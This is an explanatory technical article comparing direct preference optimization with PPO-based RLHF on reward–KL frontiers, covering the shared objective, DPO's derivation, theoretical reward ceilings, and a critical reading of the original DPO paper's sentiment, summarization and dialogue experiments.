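# DPO and PPO-based RLHF compared on the reward–KL frontier

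## What are DPO, PPO-based RLHF and a reward–KL frontier?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two ways to train a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. RLHF first fits a model of those judgements and then trains the language model against it, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO trains the language model on the judgements directly. Both methods derive from the same objective, which trades off reward, a score for response quality, against how far the model moves from its starting point. A reward–KL frontier plots how much reward each method obtains for a given amount of movement, measured by the KL divergence between the trained and starting models' probability distributions.

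In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported that DPO's frontier strictly dominated PPO's on a task of writing positive movie reviews. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the long debate that followed as fierce. He interprets the later comparisons as placing DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but says it is still widely used because it is much simpler.

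### From human choices to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions, which here are responses, is called a policy and written π(y|x). Preference training normally begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned to answer questions, using examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They freeze one copy of this model, called the reference policy π_ref, and continue training another.

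Next, the SFT model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Each comparison adds the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the dispreferred response y_l to the dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the method to language models, labelers picked the best of four texts. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to change a model's style, while the paper's summarization models used up to 60,000.

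A choice reveals which response is better but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, fills the gap by supposing that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this property.

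A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset, and this loss falls as the score of the preferred response y_w rises relative to that of the rejected response y_l. Because the network learns from a finite set of comparisons, mostly between responses similar to the reference policy's, there is little reason to trust its scores for very different text.

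### The shared objective

Training a policy for the highest possible score and nothing else tends to end badly. The policy drifts towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Both methods therefore start from an objective with a penalty in it:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

E is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy π. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the reference, in nats. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat. At β = 0.1, ten more nats of divergence improve the objective only if they raise the reward by more than one point.

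According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, where labelers judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk on regularization, Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents have dropped the KL penalty, including those for the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Much of that training uses rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to exploit than a learned score. When the reward comes from human preferences, a KL penalty against a reference is still the usual choice.

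### How PPO pursues it

At each step of PPO, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. The frozen reference model then computes the log-probability of each token in those responses, and the training program subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty for each token is β times the difference between the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token.

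What remains is to decide which tokens deserve credit. A further network, the value function, forecasts from each point in the response how much reward is still to come. The gap between forecast and outcome is the token's advantage, A. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. PPO limits the size of this correction. It takes the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the policy now and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and maximizes

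min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ε is a small number. Once a token has moved past the edge of the band in the direction that its advantage favors, there is nothing more to gain from moving it further on that batch. Then the updated policy writes a new batch and the cycle repeats. Ziegler and colleagues ran it for two million sampled responses.

PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping compares it with the policy that generated the current batch of samples, while the penalty compares it with the fixed reference. Many small updates can add up to a large change, so clipping alone does not bound the KL divergence from the reference, which a frontier plot shows.

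### How DPO avoids the reward model

DPO begins with an exact solution. For any reward function r, earlier work had already shown that the best policy under the shared objective is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This follows from dividing the objective by −β, which turns maximizing into minimizing. For each prompt, the result equals KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum lies at π = π_r. The policy π_r is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

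The obstacle is the rescaling constant Z(x), called the partition function, which is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues generated 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the sum would have more than 10^112 terms. That is too many to compute, and even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

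r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Replacing π_r with the policy in training, π, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair:

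−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score, which is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The push is strongest for pairs that the log-ratios currently misorder.

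The derivation shows that the two methods have the same target if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and training finds the exact optimum, but not that they get equally close to that target from a limited set of comparisons.

PPO samples responses from the policy throughout training, whereas DPO only computes the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to responses already in the dataset. In this sense PPO is online and DPO is offline, even when PPO's reward model is trained on human labels from the same fixed dataset. Ideally, the responses in that dataset would come from the reference policy, but people often reuse public datasets of responses generated by other models.

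### Measuring the distance

The divergence in the shared objective is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

An experimenter estimates the KL by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing the log-probability of each under both policies, and averaging the differences. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues report KL for the whole sequence in this way. If a policy writes 50-token responses and gives each token, on average, a log-probability 0.12 higher than the reference does, its KL is 6 nats. A typical response is then about e^6, or 400, times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. If the responses were twice as long with the same per-token difference, the KL would be 12 nats.

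This is the reverse KL, which is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference rarely would. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses instead, and is large when the policy almost never produces responses that the reference often does. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this contrast.

β sets the penalty per unit of KL, although people often treat it as setting the distance itself. The divergence that an experimenter measures, the realized KL, also depends on how much reward the policy can gain by moving away from the reference. In the exact solution above, r and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Training adds its own variation. Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes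 ended at quite different KLs, and for some experiments they adjusted β during the run to hold a chosen KL.

Lambert writes that β explicitly sets the KL divergence in DPO. This describes the exact solution for a given reward, but the DPO loss doesn't measure KL on the policy's own responses, so a real training run can end at a different KL. Comparing a DPO model with a PPO model at the same β, such as 0.1, may therefore mean comparing models with very different KL divergences from the reference model.

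### Reading a frontier plot

The plot has realized KL on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. Each trained policy is one point, and the reference policy sits at a KL of zero. The top left corner is best, because reward is high there and the policy is still close to the reference. To trace a curve, an experimenter trains a method several times with different values of β or different KL targets, often saving checkpoints along each run, and plots all the results. The upper edge of these points is the method's frontier. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) has a typical example, with values of β from 0.025 to 1 and a fixed sentiment classifier as the source of reward.

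Researchers can define a fixed classifier's score as the true reward, called the gold reward. A reward model fitted to preferences is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy's proxy reward can rise while its responses get worse.

One policy dominates another if it has at least as much reward at no more KL, and is strictly better on one of the two. Suppose policy A has an average reward of 0.80 at 4 nats, and policy B has 0.90 at 10 nats. Neither dominates the other, because B has more reward and A is closer to the reference. The shared objective can still rank them once β is chosen. B gains 0.10 of reward for 6 more nats, or about 0.017 per nat, so B is better for any β below that figure and A is better for any β above it.

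Suppose A came from DPO and B from PPO. The two points do not show which method is better, because they may lie at different places along the same curve. Comparing the methods requires running PPO to 4 nats or DPO to 10. If PPO reached only 0.70 at 4 nats, DPO would be ahead there, but that would not show which method is ahead at 10 nats. DPO's frontier dominates PPO's only if it is higher at every KL that both methods reach. Outside that range, the plot does not support a comparison.

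## What is the best reward any method could reach at a given KL?

For a fixed reward function, the ideal frontier is the highest average reward any policy can reach at each KL from the reference policy. DPO is derived from an exact solution, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which traces the whole frontier as β varies. A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and lowering β towards zero moves it along the frontier towards the highest reward available.

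### Why nothing lies above the curve

Write J(π) for the shared objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and π* for the exact solution at that β. In units of reward, the identity from the derivation of DPO is

J(π) = β E[log Z(x)] − β KL(π‖π*)

The divergence of π* from itself is zero, so J(π*) is the first term alone. Subtracting gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

A policy's shortfall on the objective is therefore β times its divergence from the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to treat KL-penalized training as matching a target distribution, π*, instead of maximizing a reward.

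If a policy has the same KL from the reference as π*, the two penalties cancel and the left side is the difference in average reward. The right side is never negative, so no policy at that KL can have a higher average reward than π*, whatever method produced it.

The identity also shows how far below the curve a policy lies. At β = 0.1, a policy that falls 0.02 short of the ideal reward at the same KL has a divergence of 0.2 nats from π*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved the general result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any policy that nearly matches the ideal reward within the same KL limit must be close to the ideal policy.

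The slope of the frontier follows from the same inequality. Since J(π) is at most J(π*),

average reward of π ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β E[log Z(x)]

On a frontier plot, the right side of the inequality is a straight line with slope β. Every policy lies on or below this line, and π* lies on it, so the frontier touches the line at π* and has slope β there. At the point for β = 0.1, a small increase in KL raises the best reachable reward by 0.1 per nat, which equals the penalty per nat. Further right, β is smaller and the curve is flatter.

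The KL on the plot is an average over prompts, and the ideal policy's KL varies from prompt to prompt. Because the policy uses the same β for every prompt, it moves far from the reference where the reference's responses differ greatly in reward, and hardly at all where they all score about the same.

How quickly the curve flattens depends on how the reward varies among the reference policy's responses. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ideal gain over the reference is σ√(2 KL). A gain of one standard deviation requires a KL of half a nat, two require 2 nats and four require 8. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the same expression is an upper limit for any algorithm whenever the tails of the reward are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The limit can be higher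 if the reference policy produces excellent responses more often than a normal distribution predicts.

Best-of-N sampling comes close to the limit without any training. It draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77σ above the mean, compared with 1.92σ for the ideal policy at 1.84 nats.

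### What a gap between two methods can mean

If DPO and PPO start from the same reference policy and are scored with the same true reward, they have the same ideal frontier. Any gap between them at equal KL must then come from optimization, because training stops short of the best policy for the reward being optimized, or from information, because a finite set of preferences leads the method towards a reward that differs from the true one. A network may also be unable to represent π* exactly, but both methods share this limit when they train the same network.

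In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) isolated the optimization part for PPO by estimating the ideal frontier without training a policy. For each prompt, they drew 10,000 responses from the reference, weighted each by exp(r/β), and computed the reward and KL of the weighted sample for values of β from 0.01 to 10. This method cannot produce a KL above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which it reaches when one response has all the weight.

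They then trained policies with PPO and with GRPO, a variant that replaces the value function with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a seven-billion-parameter model. After an extensive search over training settings, the best PPO and GRPO runs were still far below the ideal frontier at every KL tested, while best-of-N was on or near it.

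The same reward model trained and scored the policies, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Two tasks are weak evidence for that, but they show that PPO can fall well below the curve, so another method could beat it. The experiments left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model.

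### Which part of the KL buys reward

A policy's average reward depends on how often it obtains each score, and not on which responses obtain it. The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two. For one prompt, let R be the score r(x, y). Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π(R)‖π_ref(R)) + E[KL(π(y|R)‖π_ref(y|R))]

Here π(R) is the distribution of the policy's scores, π(y|R) is its distribution over responses with a given score, and E averages over π(R). The first term is the KL from changing the distribution of scores. The second is the KL from changing which responses appear at a given score, which does not increase reward.

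The second term is zero for the ideal policy. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, which is the same for all responses to a prompt that have the same score, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this split to answers that a program marks as correct or incorrect, and proposes penalizing changes only among the correct ones. It uses the forward KL, where the weights depend on the reference's share of correct answers, whereas in the reverse KL they depend on the trained policy's share.

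Suppose that a response is either positive, with a reward of 1, or negative, with a reward of 0, and that half of the reference's responses to a prompt are positive. The cheapest way to reach a share q of positive responses is to scale all positive responses up by one factor and all negative ones down by another. This costs

q log(q / 0.5) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.5)

| Share of positive responses | Least possible KL (nats) | β, the slope of the frontier |
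|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.910 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.218 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0 (a limit) |

The whole distance from a coin toss to a perfect score is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

Another policy might also always be positive but produce only a small selection of the positive responses, such as those that open with one particular enthusiastic phrase. Suppose these responses made up a twentieth of the reference's positive probability, and the policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference. Their total probability under the reference was 0.025, so the policy's KL is log 40, or about 3.69 nats. Of this, 0.693 nats are needed for the perfect score, and the other 3.00, which is log 20, come from the narrower choice of responses. On a frontier plot, this policy would be at the same height as the ideal one and 3 nats to the right.

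This example is idealized, with one prompt and two possible scores. A real sentiment classifier gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare, and movement between responses with nearly equal scores falls under the first term even though it barely changes the reward. The identity for J still applies. If a policy and π* have the same average reward, their objectives differ by β times the difference in their KLs, so the policy's KL exceeds that of π* by exactly KL(π‖π*). The example's numbers also don't carry over to real experiments. Rafailov and colleagues set KL targets for PPO ranging from 3 to 12 nats.

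There are reasons to expect surplus KL in practice. With a reward of 0 or 1, every policy that always succeeds has the same average reward, whether it gives one answer or thousands. Among these policies, the reference restricted to its successful answers has the lowest KL, and the exact solution approaches it as β goes to zero. Dymetman argues that a real network, which can't represent this distribution exactly, may not end up near it. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one policy succeeds 93% of the time and is close to the restricted reference. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts most of its probability on a single output. For a small enough β, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

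Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how much equally successful models can differ in KL. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning with no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy with much smaller shifts in KL. In a smaller experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. In this setting, they could calculate which correct labels required the least KL. Supervised training on those labels preserved the network's earlier skills even better than reinforcement learning did.

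The last result suggests that the surplus came from the choice of training answers, not from supervised training itself. Shenfeld and colleagues used the forward KL and didn't test DPO, so their measurements don't show the horizontal gap between DPO and PPO on a reward–KL plot.

### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

The ideal frontier assumes a known reward. A method that learns from preferences has only a finite number of comparisons, and these impose a second ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived both ceilings together. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in gold reward over the reference is at most

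σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons cover M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which prompt will come up. The reference policy is "reward-blind", meaning it chooses among the suitable answers independently of their rewards.

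The proof derives two upper bounds on the gain and keeps the smaller one. The first bound uses only the KL budget. Under the reference, the reward of the chosen response has a normal distribution. By a standard inequality, a change of K nats can raise its average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K), the same square-root curve as before.

The second argument uses only the data. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. Even with the exact reward of every response in the data, a policy could do no better than choose the best of those 2pM or a response outside the data. The expected gain from that choice is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

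With 100,000 comparisons and an illustrative p = 0.001, about 200 of the compared responses suit a given prompt, so log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3 and the data ceiling is 3.26σ. Moving the policy beyond 5.3 nats of KL doesn't raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 3.90σ.

The bound applies whether or not a method fits a reward model first, because the policy in the proof has direct access to the comparisons. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same upper limit on reward when they use the same fixed comparisons and have the same KL. The bound doesn't show how close each method comes to that limit, so it can't be used to rank them. Aouad and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. With a well-chosen set of pairs and a suitable proxy reward, the best policy for that proxy gains at least a constant fraction of the bound, even when the labels contain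 Bradley–Terry noise.

The assumptions are strong. If rewards are independent, learning about one response gives no information about a similar one, whereas a real reward model can learn from some comparisons that rudeness is bad and apply this to unseen text. The number p is a rough substitute for such generalization. A real SFT model is unlikely to be reward-blind, since its training favored good answers. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it does not cover a method that collects new human preferences as the policy changes. It does cover PPO with a reward model trained on a fixed dataset, because PPO's new samples bring no new human labels.

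To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The reference model, a language model with 4 billion parameters, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of these responses. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the labeled pairs.

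For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of selection. They tried both best-of-N and policy tilting, which weights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, as in the exact solution to the shared objective.

With the smallest proxy, noiseless labels and best-of-N, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. This is good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish sharply. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Each fit also had a free intercept and slope, so it tested the shape of the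 growth, not the height of the ceiling.

On all four prompts the researchers examined, the gold rewards were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The √(log M) shape still held. But best-of-N and tilting only select or reweight responses that the reference model has already generated. Neither updates a policy, and the experiments included no DPO or PPO training. They measure how much reward the comparisons can support when selection replaces training, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

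## What did the original DPO paper measure?

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts and replying to single messages from users. They plotted reward against KL only for the movie reviews. On that task an automatic classifier replaced human judgement, so they knew the true reward of every response. For the other two tasks they had human preferences but no true reward, so they compared win rates instead. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's response to a given alternative.

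### The sentiment experiment

The prompts were the first two to eight tokens of reviews from the film site IMDb. The reference policy was GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, after supervised fine-tuning on IMDb reviews. The gold reward came from a public classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, that scores how positive a text is. The researchers chose these models after finding that smaller ones wrote low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

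To build the preference data, the researchers sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 prefixes from the reference policy. Each set of four formed six pairs, and in each pair they labeled the continuation that the classifier rated more positive as preferred, which gave 150,000 comparisons. DPO trained directly on these comparisons. For ordinary PPO, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons for three epochs, again starting from GPT-2-large, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

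Two more PPO baselines, called PPO-GT for "ground truth", used the classifier's own score as the reward instead of a learned reward model. One was an off-the-shelf implementation with default settings. The other was the researchers' own version, with normalized rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 samples per step. Ordinary PPO also used these modifications.

The remaining baselines involved no reinforcement learning. Preferred-FT is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred continuations. Unlikelihood training raises the log-probability of the preferred continuation and lowers that of the rejected one, as DPO does, but without DPO's weighting, which shrinks the update once a pair is in the right order. On Reddit posts it produced output such as "when" repeated dozens of times, so the researchers left it out of the summarization and dialogue comparisons.

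Each run had a different setting for how conservative the policy should be:

| Method | What varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Target KL (nats) | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| Unlikelihood | Weight α on lowering the dispreferred continuation | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Preferred-FT | Random seed | not listed |

The sweep had 22 runs, which is consistent with four runs for each of DPO, unlikelihood and the three versions of PPO, plus two for Preferred-FT. After every 100 training steps until convergence, the researchers measured each policy's average gold reward and realized KL on test prompts, so each run gives many points on the plot.

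DPO had the highest reward at every KL. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that its trade-off "strictly dominates PPO", and its frontier was better than even PPO-GT's.

The plot shows little about how much the results vary between random seeds, because DPO and PPO apparently had one run per setting and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a gap that held against three versions of PPO.

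### What follows from beating PPO with the true reward

PPO-GT did worse than DPO even though it had the true reward, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain the gap. Since DPO's policies can't be above the ideal frontier, the PPO-GT runs must have been below it by at least that gap, which means they didn't reach the optimum of their own objective.

DPO and PPO-based RLHF start from the same objective, so this result does not show that DPO's is better. Rafailov and colleagues also treat the plot as evidence about "the quality of the optimization".

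The DPO paper suggests why PPO might optimize poorly. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies each sampled response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates much noisier. In the paper's analysis, the constant to subtract is β log Z(x), the term that cancels out of the DPO loss. PPO has to estimate a similar quantity, either with a value function, which can be hard to train, or by using the score of a single human-written response.

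The explanation is plausible, but no set of runs changed only this subtraction, so the experiment did not isolate its effect. The tuned version of PPO-GT normalized its rewards and still fell short. Careless tuning may not fully explain the shortfall either, since the PPO runs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues also fell short after an extensive search over settings.

The sentiment plot doesn't show how far DPO was from the ideal frontier. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) give some idea in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, which uses a close variant of the task with a different GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDb, another sentiment classifier and prompts of the same length. PPO trained on the classifier's score with a library's default settings, and DPO trained on comparisons among six sampled reviews per prompt. Best-of-N did better than both, so both had room to improve.

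Amini and colleagues also used PPO to train a policy to imitate best-of-N. Its reward depended only on how a response ranked among the reference policy's responses, which makes the scale of the classifier's scores irrelevant. They then pooled the fine-tuned policies and counted which methods supplied the points on the joint frontier:

| Vertical axis | PPO imitating best-of-N | Ordinary PPO | DPO |
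|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 4% | 42% |

Another method supplied the rest. These shares are a rough measure because they depend partly on how many settings were tried for each method. But on average reward, which Rafailov and colleagues plotted, ordinary PPO with the true reward did better than DPO. DPO did better only on win rate, which counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. The imitation policy's success also suggests that PPO's update rule can produce a good frontier on this kind of task when the reward has a suitable form.

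### How the data favored offline training

PPO-GT did not use the preference pairs, so worse pairs would have hurt DPO without affecting PPO-GT. The comparison between them therefore depends on the quality of the pairs, which was about as good as possible in the sentiment experiment.

All the responses came from the reference policy. DPO learns only from responses in its dataset, so it matters whether they resemble what the trained policy will write, a property called coverage. A policy at 3 nats typically writes responses that are about 20 times as probable as they were under the reference. A kind of review that the reference writes one time in 20 appears about 5,000 times among 100,000 sampled continuations. At 12 nats the factor is about 163,000, and a kind of review that the reference writes one time in 163,000 might not appear at all. Coverage was excellent near the reference and much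 worse at PPO's highest KL target.

The labels contained no noise, because the classifier that defined the reward also labeled every pair. Labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model would have been much noisier. If the reward is the classifier's probability of positive sentiment, the rewards of two reviews can differ by at most 1, so an entirely positive review would be preferred to an entirely negative one only 73% of the time. Human labels are noisy too. In the paper's summarization study, two people comparing the same DPO and PPO summaries agreed 65% of the time.

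Noiseless labels record which review is more positive but not by how much, so DPO could learn the classifier's ordering from them but not its exact scores. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss on such labels is therefore not, strictly, the ideal policy for the gold reward, which makes it more striking that DPO beat PPO-GT.

The experiment also used many pairs for a single attribute, about 30 times as many as the human choices in the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. The six pairs for each prefix overlap, because together they amount to one ranking of four continuations, but 25,000 rankings by a perfectly consistent judge is still a lot of data. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the same base model, classifier and method of estimating KL, but selects only 175 comparisons for DPO, one per prompt.

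The task was easy to learn from a fixed dataset. A prompt of two to eight tokens barely constrains the review, so what makes one continuation positive will usually make another positive too. A model trained to imitate film reviews also writes many positive ones before any preference training. Keeping only the most positive twentieth of the reference model's reviews gives a KL of log 20, or about 3 nats, which was PPO's lowest target. There was probably little reward left to gain beyond that, so a gap between two methods at 9 or 12 nats may mostly reflect how much of each one's KL comes from changes that barely affect sentiment.

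### The summarization result is not a frontier

For summarization, DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The training data were human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and Stiennon and colleagues had collected these choices at OpenAI. According to *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial that uses this dataset, the summaries came from several pretrained and fine-tuned models and from the people who wrote the posts. Unlike the sentiment pairs, the summaries did not come from the reference policy.

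GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, which was PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N with a learned reward model. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO was much less sensitive to temperature.

Rafailov and colleagues reported no KL for the summarization policies, so the summarization win rates are not a frontier result. People often describe them as one, perhaps because the paper prints them beside the sentiment frontier. DPO's policy may have been better than PPO's at the same KL, or it may have moved further from the reference policy. We can't tell which from DPO's β. The researchers set it to 0.5 for summarization instead of their default of 0.1, and noted that they had not meaningfully tuned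 it and might be underestimating DPO. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) later plotted reward against KL on this task.

Varying the temperature is no substitute for measuring KL. Temperature is a setting for sampling from a policy after training. At 1, the policy samples tokens according to its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature changes the distribution of responses and therefore the KL from the reference policy. At temperature 0, a policy produces only one summary for each post, so its KL from the reference at temperature 1 is minus the log of the reference's probability for that summary. If the reference gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.6, the KL is about 15 nats. Even the reference policy itself, sampled at temperature 0, would have a KL above zero from the reference at temperature 1.

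To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates with technical backgrounds, to compare pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0. The researchers also ran GPT-4 with two prompts, one asking only which summary was better and the other also asking which was more concise.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgements | Human win rate | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
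|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The human preference for DPO is modest. Its 58% win rate would have a margin of error of about six points if the 272 judgements were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because most pairs of summaries received two judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO with one prompt and PPO with the other. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because the simple one made GPT-4 favor longer, more repetitive summaries than people do. That reason is sensible, but the choice of prompt changed DPO's win rate by seven points, more than the four-point gap between DPO's and PPO's win rates against human-written summaries.

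In the table's other rows, people preferred the SFT model to PPO 43% of the time, so this PPO policy was not a large improvement on its starting point. Raising PPO's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its human win rate from an even 50% to 17%, a much larger change than replacing PPO with DPO produced.

The researchers also tested the Reddit-trained policies on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, and GPT-4 again compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO's win rate was 0.36 to PPO's 0.26 at temperature 0, and 0.31 to 0.23 at temperature 0.25. PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO did not use, so DPO's lead did not come from seeing more prompts. The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO policies can generalize about as well as PPO policies. However, the test compared only two policies at unknown distances from their reference,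 and that distance may itself affect how well a policy handles a new kind of text.

### Dialogue and the question of over-optimization

The dialogue experiment had no useful PPO policy. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. No SFT model was available, so the researchers made a reference policy by fine-tuning the open model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses. They also tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B.

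The DPO paper used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did as well or better, and was the only computationally practical method that GPT-4 judged to improve on the dataset's preferred responses. Best-of-128 is a demanding standard if its reward model is accurate, because best-of-N usually lies close to the ideal reward–KL frontier. But its KL is at most 3.9 nats, and without DPO's KL we can't tell whether the two were similarly far from the reference model. GPT-4 was also a fallible judge. In one example, a user asked for 7 plus 2, and GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, 11, over a rambling DPO response that included the correct answer.

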